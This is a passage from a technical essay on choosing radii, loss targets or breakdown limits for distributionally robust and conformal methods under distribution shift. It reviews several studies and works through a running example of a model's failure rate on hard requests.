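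Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of those scores lies below the threshold. Whether a score lies below it is a yes-or-no outcome with variance $\beta(1-\beta)$, so the square-root formula for the worst-case loss applies. Over a chi-square ball of radius $r$, coverage can fall to

$$\beta-\sqrt{r\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

or to zero if this is negative. To promise 95% throughout the ball, the developer sets this expression equal to 0.95 and solves for $\beta$. The new threshold is an ordinary percentile of the same scores, only higher.

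| Chi-square radius | Lowest coverage if the threshold stays at the 95th percentile | Percentile needed for 95% | Interval width if errors are normal, relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 92.8% | 96.8 | 1.09 |
| 0.111 | 87.7% | 98.7 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 73.2% | 99.8 | 1.56 |

The required percentile depends only on the radius and the promised coverage, not on the number of inputs or the shape of the score distribution. By the data-processing inequality, the guarantee holds for any shift in the full data within the radius, whether covariate or conditional.

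Estimating higher percentiles takes more data. With 1,000 validation scores, only about 13 lie above the 98.7th percentile and about two above the 99.8th. If the true shift is within the radius, the theorem limits the resulting loss of coverage to about 0.2 percentage points at radius 0.111 and 1.1 points at radius 1. Using a slightly higher percentile removes this loss.

A radius taken from Cauchois and colleagues' paper should be checked, because the paper defines the divergence in two ways that differ by a factor of two. Their closed form has $2\rho$ where $r$ stands above, which fits the definition they use when they introduce the divergence, $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. But next to the closed form and in their first experiment, they write $f(t)=(t-1)^2$. A radius of 0.01 in the paper could therefore mean 0.01 or 0.02 in the normalisation used here, and the required percentile would be 96.8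 or 97.3.

### Searching the validation data for a plausible shift

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius by assuming that future data may differ from present data as much as parts of the present data differ from one another. Their main procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the smallest subset that deserves protection, as a fraction $\delta$ of the data. One of their experiments uses a third.
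2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. The candidate subsets are slabs, each containing all examples that lie between two values along one direction.
3. In each direction, find the slab of at least the chosen size with the lowest coverage. Raise the threshold until the worst slab has 95% coverage in, say, 95% of the directions.
4. Convert the threshold into a radius. If a fraction $\beta$ of all scores lies below it, the radius is $(\beta-0.95)^2/(\beta(1-\beta))$. A threshold at the 98th percentile gives 0.046.

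A faster version uses half of the validation data to fit a linear regression of the scores on the inputs, which estimates the direction in which errors grow fastest. It then searches the other half for the worst subset along that direction. The regression finds the worst direction only under strong assumptions, such as one direction being the worst at every threshold. Cauchois and colleagues describe their approach to estimating shift as heuristic.

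The measured radius depends heavily on $\delta$, because in a subset that holds a fraction $\delta$ of the data, no group's share can exceed $1/\delta$ times its overall share. Suppose a developer applies the same search to the original model's failure rate and can pick out hard requests perfectly. The failure rate is then 5.6% in the worst half of the requests, 7.4% in the worst third and 20% in the worst tenth. The corresponding chi-square radii, measured on individual successes and failures, are 0.0089, 0.035 and 0.72.

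The developer has therefore exchanged one choice for another, but the new choice seems easier to make. People who know the deployment can discuss whether a model should still work if some group's share triples, while few of them could say whether the radius should be 0.035. However, the search only finds groups that its slabs can isolate. If hard requests are scattered evenly through the input space, every large slab contains about 10% of them, and the measured radius is close to zero.

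### How the robust sets performed

Cauchois and colleagues tested a fixed radius on nine regression datasets. They created shifts by giving more weight to test examples that lay further along the inputs' main direction of variation. Standard intervals often had too little coverage, even under small shifts. With a radius of 0.01, average coverage was consistently above 95% on five datasets where the standard intervals had fallen short. The measured divergences on those five all exceeded the radius, ranging from 0.02 to 3.65, so these shifts evidently reduced coverage much less than the worst shifts of the same size would have. Cauchois and colleagues had set the radius to about the median divergence of the test shifts themselves, so the experiment tests the worst-case quantile but not the method for estimating a radius.

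Cauchois and colleagues tested their estimate of the radius in image experiments. They used new test sets that other researchers had built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-classification benchmarks, by carefully repeating the original procedures. They trained a network on 70% of the original images, estimated the radius from the remaining 30%, and measured coverage on the new images. Standard sets covered 88% instead of 95% on CIFAR-10 and 80% instead of 90% on ImageNet. Robust sets had higher coverage and were not much larger, whether the radius came from random directions, from regression or from a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. This is encouraging because the estimates assume that the new images differ from the old along a single direction, and nothing suggests that they do.

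The shortfalls also give a minimum size for these shifts. Solving the formula for the divergence shows that a fall in coverage from 95% to 88% requires a chi-square divergence of at least $0.07^2/(0.95\times0.05)=0.10$. A fall from 90% to 80% requires at least 0.111, the same as in the running example, where a share of 10% also doubles. So a divergence of about 0.1 can arise even when people are trying to reproduce the original data. For image classifiers, a radius far below 0.1 seems hard to justify as protection against shift.

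Variation inside one dataset can also understate variation between datasets. *PathoSafe* examines error guarantees for medical microscopy, where many cells come from the same slide and resemble one another. When the data were re-split so that no information leaked between the parts, a guarantee calibrated on individual cells held in only 20% of the splits. A developer whose requests come from a few large customers could make the same mistake by treating each request as an independent sample of possible shifts.

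### Predicting hidden shift from visible shift

Developers usually see the inputs from a new deployment long before anyone has checked the outputs, so they can measure the covariate shift directly but not the conditional shift. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) found that the size of the covariate shift can help bound the size of the conditional shift.

Jin and colleagues used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Together, the projects contain 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect measured at the second site using all the data from the first but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the second.

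The usual approach is to adjust for the difference in characteristics and assume nothing else has changed. Prediction intervals built this way contained the other site's estimate less often than the intended 95%. In some cases they did worse than intervals that ignored shift, because they understated the remaining uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues then measured both shifts in standard deviations. Let $\phi$ be the quantity whose average is the effect, and $\phi_P(X)$ its expected value given the characteristics $X$ at the first site. With $m$ characteristics, the measures are

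$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{(\mathbb{E}_QX_j-\mathbb{E}_PX_j)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_j)}},\qquad t_{Y|X}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi-\phi_P(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\phi-\phi_P(X))}.$$

Here $t_X$ is the typical shift in an observed characteristic, and $t_{Y|X}$ is the shift in the part of the effect that those characteristics do not predict. For most pairs of sites, $t_{Y|X}$ was smaller than $t_X$. $t_{Y|X}$ also tended to be larger where $t_X$ was larger, as between American and foreign sites. Other measures, which lacked this standardisation, either did not show the pattern or gave much wider prediction intervals.

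The square of a standardised shift is also the smallest chi-square divergence that can produce it. In the running example, the hard share rises by a third of its standard deviation, so the divergence is at least (1/3)², or about 0.111.

### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which shift resembles a second round of sampling. The population is made up of a large number $M$ of equally likely pieces. Shift multiplies the probability of each piece by an independent random weight, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. When $M$ is large, the resulting change in the average of any characteristic is approximately normally distributed. Measured in standard deviations of the characteristic, the typical size of this change, $\delta_M$, is the same for every characteristic, observed or not, so the changes in the observed characteristics indicate how much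 the unobserved ones are likely to have moved. (This $\delta_M$ is unrelated to the subset size above.) A typical shift of one third of a standard deviation is as large as the sampling error in the average of only nine people.

The model also suggests why worst-case sets are so conservative. If each piece's probability changes by about 10%, the chi-square divergence of the whole distribution is about 0.01. Most of the changes cancel, so the average of any one characteristic typically moves by only about $0.1/\sqrt M$ standard deviations. A ball of radius 0.01 allows that average to move by 0.1 standard deviations, $\sqrt M$ times as far. Whole-distribution confidence sets are too large for the same reason.

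Jin and colleagues built prediction intervals for the other site's estimate by assuming that the conditional shift was no larger than the covariate shift. For most hypotheses, these intervals contained the estimate at least about 95% of the time. Worst-case intervals based on a KL ball also reached 95% coverage but were much wider. When Jin and colleagues had results for other hypotheses at the same sites, they used the past ratios of $t_{Y|X}$ to $t_X$ to set the limits. Coverage was again close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as those that used the true ratios.

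For a machine-learning model, the limit of one on this ratio may be too low. In an experiment, part of the variation in $\phi$ comes from randomly assigning treatments, and that part does not shift between sites. A model's failure rate has no comparable part, apart from any randomness in how it generates answers. With many uncorrelated input features, the random-shift model then implies that the conditional shift exceeds the covariate shift about 32% of the time. A 95% confidence limit would be 1.96.

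Suppose the inputs in the running example have typically shifted by a third of a standard deviation. Adjusting for the new mix of requests gives a predicted failure rate of 5.6%. The variation that the kind of request does not explain has a standard deviation of 18.3 points. Even without a worst-case assumption, a ratio of 1 allows the failure rate to rise by a third of that, or 6.1 points, to 11.7%, and a ratio of 1.96 allows it to reach 17.6%.

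Sampling error raises the measured value of both shifts, which makes them look more alike. With 100 people at each site, the measured shift is about 0.14 standard deviations even when nothing has changed. Some of the agreement at small sites may therefore come from sampling error, and a developer with 10,000 requests may not see the same agreement.

Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these projects, where people try to keep conditions the same and differences arise from many small accidents. As counterexamples, they give studies that deliberately recruit students at one site and middle-aged people at another, or that intentionally change the experimental materials. In the running example, the random-shift model is at least plausible if the hard share drifts up as the user base changes. But if the share doubles because the developer has started selling the model to law firms,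 one characteristic has changed a lot for a specific reason, and the average shift in the others is a poor guide to what else has changed.

### Radii that vary with the context

A fixed radius stays the same in calm and turbulent periods. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a new radius each day from recent conditions. The task is to divide money among 20 American stocks, using daily returns from 2018 to June 2026. A second network predicts seven scenarios for the next day's returns, which form the base distribution. The radius limits how far the worst case can be from them.

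The radius network learns from past forecast errors. If $e$ is the size of the error on a given day and $r$ the predicted radius, its main training loss is

$$0.9\,(e-r)\ \text{ if } e>r,\qquad 0.1\,(r-e)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The loss penalises each unit of shortfall in the radius nine times as heavily as each unit of excess, so its average is lowest when the radius exceeds the error on 90% of days with similar conditions. Further terms penalise large radii and poor investment results. The resulting radius describes how far a single day's returns may land from the forecast, not how far the distribution of returns has moved, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier radii.

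The learned radius exceeded the error on about 75.5% of the 515 test days, short of the 90% target. Guo attributes the shortfall to the terms that favour small radii and good returns. But coverage was still 75.3% without the size penalty and 75.0% without the final training on investment results. Unless the two interact, something else seems responsible. A likely explanation is that the relation between market conditions and forecast errors changed after the training period, which would itself be a conditional shift.

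The learned radius averaged 24.3, about 31% smaller than the fixed radius of 35.4 chosen on validation data. Annual return was slightly lower with the learned radius, at 26.3% compared with 27.5%, and losses on the worst days were almost the same. In the quarter of days with the largest learned radii, the return was 30.2% with the learned radius and 28.5% with the fixed one, but in the quarter with the smallest, it was 23.2% compared with 26.8%. The learned radius averaged 26.6 in the first group and 22.4 in the second, so it did not adapt much. Guo used one set of stocks and one split of the data, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The study gives little reason to prefer a predicted radius to a fixed one.

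Guo recommends a conformal correction for users who need the full 90% coverage. The correction would adjust the radius using errors from a separate calibration period, and the coverage would hold only if later errors resembled those.

### Do future shifts resemble past ones?

All of these methods assume that the next shift will resemble the shifts in the data. The simplest version of this assumption is that if the past shifts and the next one are ranked by size, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank. Under this assumption, if a developer has measured $K$ shifts and sets the radius to the largest, the next shift will exceed it with probability $1/(K+1)$. Five past shifts therefore give 83% confidence that the radius covers the next shift, and 95% confidence requires 19 past shifts. Collecting more requests from each population makes the measured distances more accurate but doesn't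 change this probability.

Few developers have 19 separate shifts. Twelve monthly samples give 66 pairwise distances, but these are not independent, because one unusual month affects 11 of them. Jin and colleagues' 680 studies likewise come from only 65 sites. Cauchois and colleagues produce many artificial shifts by searching for subsets, but all of these shifts come from a single sample.

The evidence for the assumption is better when the causes of shift stay the same. Differences between the replication sites were similar from one hypothesis to the next, and the new image datasets came from people following the old procedure. But Guo's forecasts were applied to a later market, where coverage fell well short of the target. A new product, a new group of users or an attack on the model would change the causes of shift more than any of these.

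A developer can check the assumption by setting the radius from earlier shifts and counting how many later ones exceed it. This check also needs a long record. If the radius covers 90% of shifts, as intended, five or more of the next 20 will exceed it only 4% of the time, so seeing five would be good evidence that it is too small. But if it covers only 75%, as Guo's radius did for forecast errors, fewer than five of the 20 will exceed it about 41% of the time, and the check will miss the problem.

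## Choosing a detection error or a loss target instead of a radius

A developer with no record of past shifts still has to choose a radius, which is hard to judge directly. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) gives this difficulty as one reason for replacing the radius with another setting. It is easier to say how many failures a service can tolerate, or how often a test may miss a change. Several methods start from such a number and either derive the radius from it or use no radius.

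### Shifts that a test would often miss

The idea of using a detection error comes from economics. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, describe an investor who has a probability model of the economy, doubts it, and prepares for the worst nearby alternative. They argue that he should worry only about alternatives that his data cannot easily rule out. If an alternative were true and a test on those data could almost always distinguish it from his model, he would already have noticed that his model was wrong.

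The test compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, which the investor considers equally likely beforehand. He observes $n$ data points and chooses the distribution that makes them more probable. With $T=\sum_i \ln\big(q(z_i)/p(z_i)\big)$, the detection error probability is the average of the two ways to go wrong:

$$e=\tfrac12\,\Pr_P(T>0)+\tfrac12\,\Pr_Q(T<0).$$

The detection error is the lowest average error that any test can achieve. It is 50% when the distributions are identical and approaches zero as they move apart or the data accumulate.

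The link to the radius is easiest to derive for a normal distribution with standard deviation one, whose mean is 0 under $P$ and $m$ under $Q$. The test then amounts to asking whether the sample mean lies above or below the midpoint $m/2$. The sample mean has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, so the midpoint is $\sqrt n\,m/2$ standard errors from either true mean, and each kind of error has probability $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,m/2)$. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $m^2/2$. Substituting it for $m$ gives

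$$e=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{n\,\mathrm{KL}}{2}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{2\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(e)\big)^2}{n}.$$

Anderson and colleagues calculate these errors for 200 quarters of data. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations has a detection error of 19.8%, as the formula predicts, and a shift of 0.40 has an error of 0.2%. For other distributions the formula is an approximation that works best for small shifts and large samples. The last column below shows the formula applied to the individual results of the model in the running example.

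| Detection error | KL radius | Chi-square radius | Worst-case failure rate with 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.42/n$ | $2.83/n$ | 4.12% |
| 16% | $1.92/n$ | $3.84/n$ | 4.17% |
| 10% | $3.28/n$ | $6.57/n$ | 4.29% |
| 1% | $10.8/n$ | $21.6/n$ | 4.69% |

The 16% row gives the 95% confidence radius for a single loss. If two means lie 1.96 standard errors apart, their midpoint is 0.98 standard errors from each, and a normal variable falls beyond that point 16% of the time.

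A detection error has the advantage of keeping its meaning from one problem to the next. In methods that penalize distance instead of limiting it, the same penalty can mean different things in different problems. Anderson and colleagues compared two economies, one with persistent growth and one without. At the same penalty, the worst case was easier to detect in the economy with persistent growth. They conclude that the penalty should change with the environment, and that detection errors can guide the change.

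They also admit that their test is too simple in some ways, since it compares only two models, gives both errors equal weight, and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data. A detection error also doesn't measure how a shift affects the loss.

### Two applications

Pouzo and Presno (2015), in *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia*, used detection errors to check a radius they had chosen by other means. They explain the high interest rates on Argentine government bonds by supposing that lenders distrust their own model of the country's output. After fitting this account to Argentine data, they asked whether the lenders' distrust was plausible. They accepted any feared model with a detection error of at least 20%, a threshold taken from earlier work, and the lenders' feared model had an error of 31%.

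That figure assumes 240 quarters of data, which they chose to make their result comparable with earlier studies. Their own data covered 74 quarters, and the error would have been considerably higher with that sample. It would take about 700 quarters to bring the error down to 20%. By the normal formula, using 74 quarters instead of 240 makes the radius 3.2 times as large at the same detection error, so the choice of $n$ can matter more than the choice between a 20% and a 10% error.

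A shift that is hard to detect can still have a large effect on rare events. In Pouzo and Presno's model, lenders act as if the chance of default in the next quarter were 2.2% on average, while the actual chance is 0.9%. Most defaults in the model happen when output is in its lowest tenth, so Pouzo and Presno also tried a test restricted to that range. This test needs about 430 quarters before it rejects the lenders' pessimistic model even 5% of the time.

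Bonhomme and Weidner (2018), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, use the detection error to choose the radius. Their distance is twice the KL divergence, and their radius is $4(\Phi^{-1}(p))^2/n$ for a chosen error $p$, which is the formula above in different units. A test then confuses any distribution in the set with the reference model at least a fraction $p$ of the time. In the original economic approach, the error refers only to the worst case for one decision. Bonhomme and Weidner prefer one set for the whole problem so that they can compare estimators on equal terms. They mention values of $p$ such as 1% and 5%, both much more cautious than Pouzo and Presno's 20%, and suggest reporting results for several.

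Their justification comes from Huber and Ronchetti's textbook on robust statistics. Ordinary diagnostic tests should catch large deviations, and robustness should insure against those too small for the tests to catch. This is sensible as long as practitioners run the tests.

### Which data the test should use

If $n$ is the size of the sample used to build the model, a detection error gives almost the same radius as a confidence level and has the same weakness. With 10,000 requests and a detection error of 10%, the doubling of hard requests is a KL shift of 0.044, about 135 times the radius.

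The doubling is also very easy to detect. By the formula, a developer needs about 75 requests labelled as ordinary or hard to tell a hard share of 20% from one of 10% with an average error of 10%. An exact binomial calculation for 75 requests gives an error of 11%. If the developer records only whether each answer failed, the number of requests needed rises to about 850. By the economists' standard, a developer with 10,000 requests has no reason to prepare for the doubling.

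This conclusion follows only if a test on the 10,000 requests could have detected the shift. Anderson and colleagues' investor observes a single continuing economy, so his past data are evidence about the model he will use tomorrow. The developer collected the requests before deployment, so no test on them can detect a shift that happens later.

A better choice for $n$ seems to be the number of deployment requests that the developer will label before the next chance to correct the model. A developer who labels 75 requests a week could then use a KL radius of 0.044, so that robust training covers roughly the shifts that a week of checking would often miss. This radius shrinks as the developer labels more requests in that period, but not as the training data grow. If the developer labels none, there is no finite radius.

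Even so, the radius is probably too small, because the formula assumes a test designed for one known alternative. A real monitor has to detect many kinds of change at once and will miss more of them. The approach is also limited to KL and similar divergences, because a Wasserstein ball around a sample, however small, includes distributions that move every example slightly to a value not in the sample. A single observation would reveal such a shift.

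### An acceptable loss in place of a radius

A developer can instead start from a loss target. In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) propose a method for finding a solution that is good enough across many distributions rather than the best one for the worst case. They had small samples in mind. For example, a year of records gives a weekly planning problem only about 52 observations.

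The user sets a target $\tau$ for the expected loss. The method then finds the model whose loss rises above the target as slowly as possible as the distribution moves away from the sample:

$$k_\tau=\min_{\theta,\;k\ge 0}\Big\{k:\;\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z)\le \tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every } Q\Big\}.$$

The number $k_\tau$ is the fragility. There is no radius because the condition applies to every distribution, with an allowance that grows with distance from the sample. The allowance is zero at distance zero, so the average loss on the sample must not exceed $\tau$. A higher target lets the user accept a worse average in return for lower fragility.

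In the running example, with ordinary and hard requests one unit apart, the original model's failure rate rises by 18 points per unit of distance. Its fragility at a target $\tau$ is $0.18-(\tau-0.038)/0.9$, or 0.176 for a target of 4.2%. The steadier model's failure rate does not rise, so its fragility is zero at any target it meets. The method therefore selects the original model for targets between 3.8% and 4.5%, and the steadier model for targets from 4.5% to 20%. Robust training with a Wasserstein ball also switches from the original model to the steadier one, at a radius of 0.039. A developer who cannot interpret that radius may well be able to decide whether stability is worth 0.7 points more failures in normal conditions.

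But the target limits the loss only under the base distribution, and it is easy to misread as a ceiling under shift. Suppose the developer decides that users can tolerate 10% failures, sets $\tau$ to 10%, and has only the original model. The fragility is then 0.111, which guarantees a failure rate of at most 11.1% when the hard share doubles. That bound is above the 10% the developer meant to allow and about twice the actual rate of 5.6%. At a target of 20%, both models have zero fragility, so the developer can no longer use the method to choose between them.

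### Evidence on targets and radii

Long, Sim and Zhou report better performance on new data in a portfolio problem and an inventory problem. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites a study of well-known datasets in which satisficing generally did better than robust optimisation when cross-validation set both the target and the radius.

A 2025 theorem by Wang and co-authors, which Li and colleagues describe, makes these results harder to interpret. For Wasserstein sets and convex problems, the two methods have the same family of solutions, so for any target, some radius gives the same solution. Where the theorem applies, any advantage after cross-validation must come from which radii and targets the researchers tried, or from chance.

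Searching over loss targets may find solutions that a search over radii would skip. In Li and colleagues' worked example, the user picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and every observation in the base is $z=1$. Ordinary training and robust training at any radius below 1 both pick $x=1$. At a radius of 1, every $x$ is equally good. Satisficing with a target average loss of 0.6 gives $x=0.4$. If $z$ later moves to 3, the loss is 0.2 with this choice and 2 with ordinary training, but if $z$ stays at 1, the losses are 0.6 and 0.

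The same target can also imply different amounts of caution under the two methods. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) studies a seller who does not know how much buyers value a good. For the same revenue target, satisficing corresponds to a larger radius than robust optimisation does and leads to lower prices for every buyer who has a chance of getting the good.

Li and colleagues compared the methods under distribution shift by giving both the same partial information. Their bound for satisficing parallels the one for robust training. If $\Delta$ is the size of the shift, $J$ the lowest expected loss in the base population and $a$ the amount by which the target exceeds the lowest average loss in the sample, then with high probability

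$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\ell(\hat\theta_\tau,Z)\;\le\;J+k_\tau\,\Delta+a+\text{sampling error}.$$

The whole distance counts here, but each unit adds only $k_\tau$ to the loss bound. This is never more than $L$, the steepest slope of any candidate's loss, which is the amount each unit outside the ball adds under robust training.

When the user knows how large the shift will be but not its direction, a fixed radius gives a better bound than satisficing. Li and colleagues set the radius to the known size and the target to the worst loss that the ordinary model could have within that radius. Both bounds then include the same penalty for caution, apart from sampling error, but the fixed radius covers the whole shift, while the satisficing bound still includes the term $k_\tau\Delta$. In their two-product simulation, satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training, by a margin that grew with the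 size of the shift.

When the user knows the direction but not the size, satisficing can be better. With the radius at a guessed distance, the target is the ordinary model's loss after the guessed shift. Up to sampling error, satisficing has the lower bound if

$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\;\le\;1-\frac{k_\tau}{L},$$

that is, if the guess is far enough below the truth. If the guess is right or too high, the theory does not settle which method is better. The radius then covers the shift, but its penalty is larger because it also guards against directions that the user knows to be irrelevant.

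Suppose a developer expects the hard share to rise from 10% to 12%, but it rises to 20%. The candidates are the original model, the steadier one and the earlier third model, which fails on 31% of hard requests. For these, $L$ is 0.30, the target is 4.16% and the fragility is 0.176. The guessed shift is 0.2 times the true shift, well below the limit of 0.41, and the bounds are 5.9% for satisficing and 6.6% for the radius. Both methods still select the original model, which fails on 5.6% of requests after the shift. They would select the same model for any plausible guess here, because the known direction of the shift is also the worst one.

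In Li and colleagues' inventory simulation with ten stores, satisficing cost less than robust training when the guess was far too low. But when ordering in advance was expensive and the guess was too high, satisficing cost more than robust training and, at still higher guesses, more than ordinary training. In the two-product problem, satisficing also got worse quickly as the guess increased if demand rose mainly for the product whose shortages cost less.

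The comparison is limited evidence about targets chosen by judgment, because the target in all of these cases is the loss after an assumed shift. The user therefore still has to estimate the size of the shift. The main argument for using a target was that the user could set it by deciding what loss is acceptable, and none of these simulations set it that way.

### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

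The breakdown radius uses the acceptable loss as an actual upper limit. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the smallest change in its environment that pushes its performance past a permissible threshold. They argue that an acceptable loss of performance is more intuitive than a plausible size of shift, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes the same argument.

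For the chi-square divergence, this is the formula from empirical likelihood for the least divergence that moves a mean. With a limit $c$ above the mean loss,

$$r_{\text{break}}=\frac{(c-\mathbb{E}_P\ell)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)},$$

as long as the shift makes no probability negative. The variance depends on which shifts the developer allows. If any reweighting of individual successes and failures is possible, it is $0.038\times0.962$. If only the mix of ordinary and hard requests can change, it is $0.054^2$.

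| Limit on failures | Breakdown radius, any reweighting | Breakdown radius, mix only | Hard share at which the mix breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0039 | 0.049 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 1.32 | 44% |
| 15% | 0.34 | 4.3 | 72% |
| 25% | 1.23 | None | None |

Doubling the hard requests gives a divergence of 0.111, which is larger than the breakdown radius of 0.105, yet the failure rate is 5.6%, far below the 10% limit. The breakdown radius means only that some shift of that size brings the failure rate to the limit, and most shifts of that size raise it much less.

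The two columns can also rank models differently. If any reweighting is allowed, the steadier model has a breakdown radius of 0.070 for the 10% limit, so it looks less robust than the original. If only the mix can change, it never reaches the limit. The last column seems the most useful to a developer, who may have some idea whether hard requests could make up 44% of the total.

The breakdown radius can also serve as a design goal. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a form of satisficing in which the user looks for the largest uncertainty set that meets a target. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) applies this idea to decisions that must keep a system within safe limits. The user fixes a tolerable cost and a tolerable probability of leaving the safe region,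 then maximises the radius over which the decision satisfies both. In numerical tests, this gave slightly more robust decisions on new data than fixing the radius and minimising the probability of failure, and it was usually easier to compute.

### The s-value

Statisticians use a similar measure for research findings. A p-value covers only sampling error, so a finding with a tiny p-value may still reverse in another population. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, look for the nearest distribution in which an estimated quantity $\psi$, such as the slope of a regression, is zero:

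$$s=\max_Q\big\{e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}:\ \psi(Q)=0\big\}.$$

A value near 1 means that a small shift could reverse the sign, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting could. When $\psi$ is the mean of a variable $Z$, finding $s$ only requires minimising $\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\lambda Z}$ over a single number $\lambda$. For quantities that are not simple averages, the search may stop at a distribution that is not the nearest one that reverses the sign.

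The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have almost the same regression slope and p-value, but their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. A directional version of the s-value allows only one variable's distribution to change and keeps the conditional distribution of the other variables given that one fixed. If only the input's distribution can change, the first dataset's value falls to 0 but the second's stays at 0.63. The second dataset follows a curve, so the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

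To apply the s-value to a loss limit, let $Z$ be the loss minus the limit. For the original model and a limit of 10%, the s-value is 0.96 under any reweighting and 0.67 if only the mix of requests can change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking, but for those who want a cut-off, they recommend treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. By that rule, the model is unstable in both cases. In the example, 0.6 corresponds exactly to a rise in the hard share from 10% to 50%, a far larger change than the doubling. Gupta and Rothenhäusler add that any threshold should depend on how much shift one expects, so choosing it again requires judging the size of the shift.

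### How firmly a limit settles the answer

A breakdown radius depends heavily on the chosen limit. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% makes the radius 27 times larger, because it grows with the square of the distance between the limit and the current failure rate. Two people who disagree modestly about acceptable failures will therefore disagree widely about how robust the model is. But they can discuss the limit with users, and a contract or safety rule may already state it.

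Estimating the breakdown radius also takes data. The earlier confidence interval from 10,000 requests, 3.44% to 4.19%, puts the breakdown radius for the 10% limit between about 0.084 and 0.130. Namkoong and colleagues prove that estimation requires more data when the limit allows a large deterioration. The estimate can be badly wrong for rare errors. For the earlier example of a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 requests, with a limit of once in 1,000, the true breakdown radius is 0.0081, but a test that happens to contain no such error gives an infinite estimate.

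For common failures, the developer can combine the limit with a detection error and avoid choosing a radius. By checking 100 labelled answers from deployment, the developer can distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 3.8% with an average error of about 10%. This works for any kind of shift, because any shift that breaks the limit raises the count of failures. The check cannot help with training, and it is useful only if the developer can label 100 answers before the failures do much harm.

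## Does the size of the set matter if its shape is wrong?

Most of the methods so far assume a type of ambiguity set and choose only its radius. Critics object that a set can be the right size and still contain the wrong distributions. Its worst case then comes from a shift that nobody expects, and a better estimate of the radius does not help.

In the running example, a chi-square ball over individual results needs a radius of 0.111 to contain the doubling of hard requests. The doubling gives a failure rate of 5.6%, but the worst case in the ball is 10.2%, because the ball also allows extra weight on the particular requests that the model failed.

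The variance of the loss explains the size of the gap. The worst-case rise is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, by the square-root formula. Only 8% of the variance comes from the difference between ordinary and hard requests, and the rest is variation among requests of the same kind. A change in the mix of ordinary and hard requests can therefore produce only $\sqrt{0.08}$, or 28%, of the rise that the ball allows, which is 1.8 points out of 6.4.

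Shrinking the ball does not solve this. At a radius of 0.0089 the worst-case failure rate is 5.6%, as it should be, but the ball no longer contains the doubling. This radius also gives the right rate only for this model. The steadier model fails on 4.5% of each kind of request, so the doubling leaves its failure rate at 4.5%, but the same ball gives a worst case of 6.5%.

### Why the radius does not change the choice of classifier

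In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied the case where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the set is an f-divergence ball over individual results. They proved that the worst-case failure rate rises with the ordinary failure rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Changing the radius therefore changes the worst-case rate but not the ranking of the models.

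The proof starts from any reweighting that attains the worst case. Replace the weights on the failures with their average, and do the same for the successes. The failure rate stays the same, and because $f$ is convex, the divergence cannot rise. It is therefore enough to consider reweightings that treat all failures alike and all successes alike. If such a reweighting moves the failure rate from $e$ to $q$, its divergence is

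$$D(q,e)=e\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right),$$

and the worst case is the largest $q$ for which $D(q,e)\le r$. Nothing about the model matters except $e$.

If the first model's worst case $q$ is below 100%, a second model with a higher failure rate $e'$ also has a higher worst case. When $e'$ is at least $q$, this follows because the second model's worst case is above $e'$. When $e'$ lies between $e$ and $q$, $q$ is closer to $e'$ than to $e$, so $D(q,e')$ is less than $r$ and the second model's failure rate can rise past $q$ before the divergence reaches $r$.

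For the chi-square divergence, the worst-case failure rate is $e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$, which reaches 100% at a radius of $r=(1-e)/e$, or 25.3 for the original model. The table compares the two models' worst-case rates.

| Chi-square radius | Original, individual results | Steadier, individual results | Original, mix only | Steadier, mix only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.0089 | 5.6% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
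| 0.111 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 25.2% | 9.2% | 4.5% |

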